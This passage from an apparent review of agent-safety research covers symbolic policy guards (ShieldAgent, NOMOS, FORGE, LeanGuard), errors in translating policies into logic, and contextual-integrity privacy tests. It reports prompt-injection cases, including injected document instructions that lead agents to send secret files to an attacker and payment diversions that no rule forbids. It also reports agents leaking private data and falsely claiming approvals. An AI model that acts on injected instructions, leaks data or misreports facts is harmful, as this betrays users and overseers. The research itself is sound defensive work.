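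Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, still rely on language models for much of the work. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents, makes vague ones more specific, and sorts them by the action they govern, such as deleting data. Before an agent acts, ShieldAgent uses searches, classifiers and other tools to decide which facts hold. A Markov logic network then compares two situations that differ only in whether the agent takes the action. ShieldAgent allows the action if

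P(with the action) − P(without it) ≥ ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the user sets.

Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of web agents, some of which broke a policy under attack. It classified 90.4% of runs correctly when the attack targeted the agent's memory and 91.7% when it targeted the web pages the agent visited, with false alarm rates of 5.6% and 4.0%. Asking GPT-4o about every rule in turn gave about 82% accuracy and false alarm rates of 15% to 18%. But ShieldAgent took more than 30 seconds and about ten GPT-4o queries per run. Many violations also still occurred in live use. On the software site GitLab, ShieldAgent raised the share of successful tasks that complied with the policy from 22.8% to 50.7%.

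Several systems from 2026 use a language model only to translate the policy into rules in advance, if at all. An ordinary program then checks each tool call against those rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) report that such a check takes microseconds. Their program accepts facts from tool results and from the user, but not from the agent, so an agent that wrongly reports a customer's approval cannot satisfy a rule that requires it.

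*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which also tracks what influenced an action. One of its rules blocks a message that goes to an outsider, was influenced by something untrusted, and may carry sensitive data. In a small test, an agent had to summarise a document that contained an attacker's instructions. The agent sent secret files to the attacker in all five trials when it had only a warning in its prompt, but never when rules of this kind were enforced.

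*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves that its checking program applies its rules exactly as the formal definition requires. The table gives percentages for all three systems, but the rows are not comparable because the tests differ.

| System and test | Successful attacks: without rules | With rules | Ordinary tasks completed: without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
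| NOMOS, banking | 46.5 | 0.0 | 79.2 | 70.8 |
| FORGE, office and banking tasks | 14.1 | 0.9 | 83.7 | 62.5 |
| LeanGuard, direct attacks | 57.9 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 12.5 |

The protection is much stronger than most of what the vision systems achieved, but it can make agents fail more tasks. LeanGuard's task success fell to 12.5% in one test because the agent had permission to read records but not to change anything. When the rules fitted the job, as in customer service, task success fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%. In those tests, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the rules and none with them.

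An attacker can still look for a harmful action that the rules allow. The banking policy in NOMOS permits payments to accounts that the user has named or has paid before. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent diverted a payment to a payee in the account's history, which broke no rule. An altered image can similarly pass a consistency check if its false labels are consistent with each other.

In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a certified guard either enforces its policy, assuming the facts are right, or limits the risk under stated statistical assumptions. Neither is a proof that the agent is safe in general.

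Such rules also require someone to state what the agent must not do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 safety and security tests for agents and found that 85% set no requirement that anyone could verify. One test tells the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" but does not define the word. In three tests with definite requirements, symbolic checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and nearly all of those checks were simple. The agents in these three tests had narrow jobs, such as working for an airline or a hospital, where people can list the permitted actions. The work of a general assistant gives people much less to base rules on.

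### Errors in turning text into rules

A model that translates a written policy into logic can make mistakes. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives typical examples. The model may omit "for all", add a premise that is not in the text, or call the same relation "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a logic solver treats as two unrelated relations. Any of these mistakes can reverse the solver's answer.

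Yu and colleagues found that 37% of the candidate rules a language model extracted for an airline, and 13% of those for a shop, could not work as written because of such errors. For example, the instruction to authenticate a customer before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers. A person would infer the exception, but a program applies the rule literally. Automatic checks against the list of tools caught these errors.

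Other errors appear only when a rule is used. In another test, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded runs and found that one rule that looked sound blocked 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had completed their task properly.

After the repairs, the share of record-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. But the first figure is 36.8% if the clause about asking the customer for confirmation is read as letting one confirmation cover a batch of changes. The people who wrote the policy might not agree on which reading they meant, but a logical rule has to encode one.

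A high number of blocked actions does not show that a policy was translated well into code. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule policy for a medical records agent, of which Hong and colleagues had coded 23 rules by hand. When they replayed recorded runs, the translated rules blocked more of them than the hand-coded rules did, which they treat as a sign of wider coverage. But on ordinary tasks with no attack, the translated rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that applied most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and ask for confirmation. Even when the agents already ran under the 23 hand-coded rules, the translated ones blocked 85 of the 86 runs with an attempted change. Runs that only looked up records often went through, and across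 all ordinary runs the rules blocked 30% to 58%. A hospital that added the rules to these agents could have used them to look up many records but to change almost none. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes a way to check a translation into logic without a correct version to compare it with. A model turns the text into logic, turns the logic back into text, and translates that text into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch reveals an error in at least one step. A match does not show that the first translation is correct, because if it drops a condition and the later steps are accurate, both formulas will lack that condition. Palumbo and colleagues state that translation by a language model carries no formal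 guarantee, and they require people to validate the rules before use.

### One medical fact and two recipients

Rules can also govern what an assistant reveals. The information at risk here is in the user's inbox or calendar, which the assistant is meant to read, not in memorised training data. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. Whether it does depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) use this theory to test agents.

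Suppose an assistant at a clinic drafts two emails containing the sentence "Ann has epilepsy", one to the neurologist who will treat Ann and one to her employer, whom she has not told. A filter that only checks the text for personal data must treat both emails alike. Blocking both withholds a fact the neurologist needs for treatment, while allowing both reveals the diagnosis to the employer, so the filter makes a mistake even if it recognises every diagnosis.

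A written norm can include what the filter leaves out:

contains(message, diagnosis of p) ∧ sent to(message, r) ⇒ treats(r, p) ∨ consents(p, r).

This allows the first email and blocks the second, but it is only as reliable as the facts it uses. If the clinic's staff database shows who treats Ann, an attacker has to tamper with the database, whereas a convincing email is enough if a language model infers it from an email signed "Dr Smith".

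Norms can also conflict, unlike rules about the shape of a stop sign. If Ann drives a bus, one norm protects her diagnosis and another may require warning her employer. In FORGE, a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that allows it, so the assistant would not warn the employer. This answer is clear, but a doctor or judge might weigh the danger to passengers and decide otherwise.

### Teaching models the norms

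Most tests of contextual integrity leave such decisions to the language model. Goel and Gurevych gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks, such as sending a colleague a list of office supplies from a shopping list that also contained personal items. For each task, they specified what the agent had to share and what it had to leave out. On average, the agents shared everything necessary in 68.8% of tasks and leaked something in 67.9%. But an agent could be useful without leaking often. Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything necessary in 81.2% of tasks and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.6% and leaked in 98.3%. Because the researchers had searched for tasks on which other agents leaked, the figures can be used to compare agents but not to predict leakage in everyday use.

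Three simple interventions lowered leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among the tasks that agents attempted, and also made the agents more useful. Other studies found a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. In *CI-Work* (2026), models that passed on more of the necessary information in workplace tasks also tended to leak more (correlation 0.40). *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that prompting models to reason about contextual integrity reduced leakage but made them less helpful, though leakage still fell on a measure that accounts for helpfulness.

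*LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a less encouraging study. GPT-5's privacy violation rate rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks it did for a user grew from one to 40, and reached 25.1% when it ran the same prompt five times. An average for single tasks can therefore understate what a regular user eventually reveals. Prompts that stressed privacy led models to share everything or nothing.

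Training may work better than prompting. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) first prompted models to reason about what they should disclose, then used reinforcement learning to reward good decisions. With only about 700 artificial examples, they substantially reduced improper disclosure while maintaining task performance. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test with human annotations, where leakage fell by up to 40%, according to a summary by PaperNotes.

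Further training can also undo what a model has learned. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), GPT-4.1 made the right decision in 91% of PrivacyLens cases before it was fine-tuned on harmless data that rewarded helpfulness, and in 6% afterward. Fine-tuning would not have changed a rule in a separate program, although it might have made the model worse at supplying the facts the rule needs.

Sometimes the necessary facts are missing. Yi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, used models' explanations of their decisions to identify which details of a situation were unclear, then filled them in. This raised precision by up to 13.3% and recall by up to 22.3%. A logical rule needs the same details. If nobody has recorded whether Ann consented, the program must either block the email or guess.
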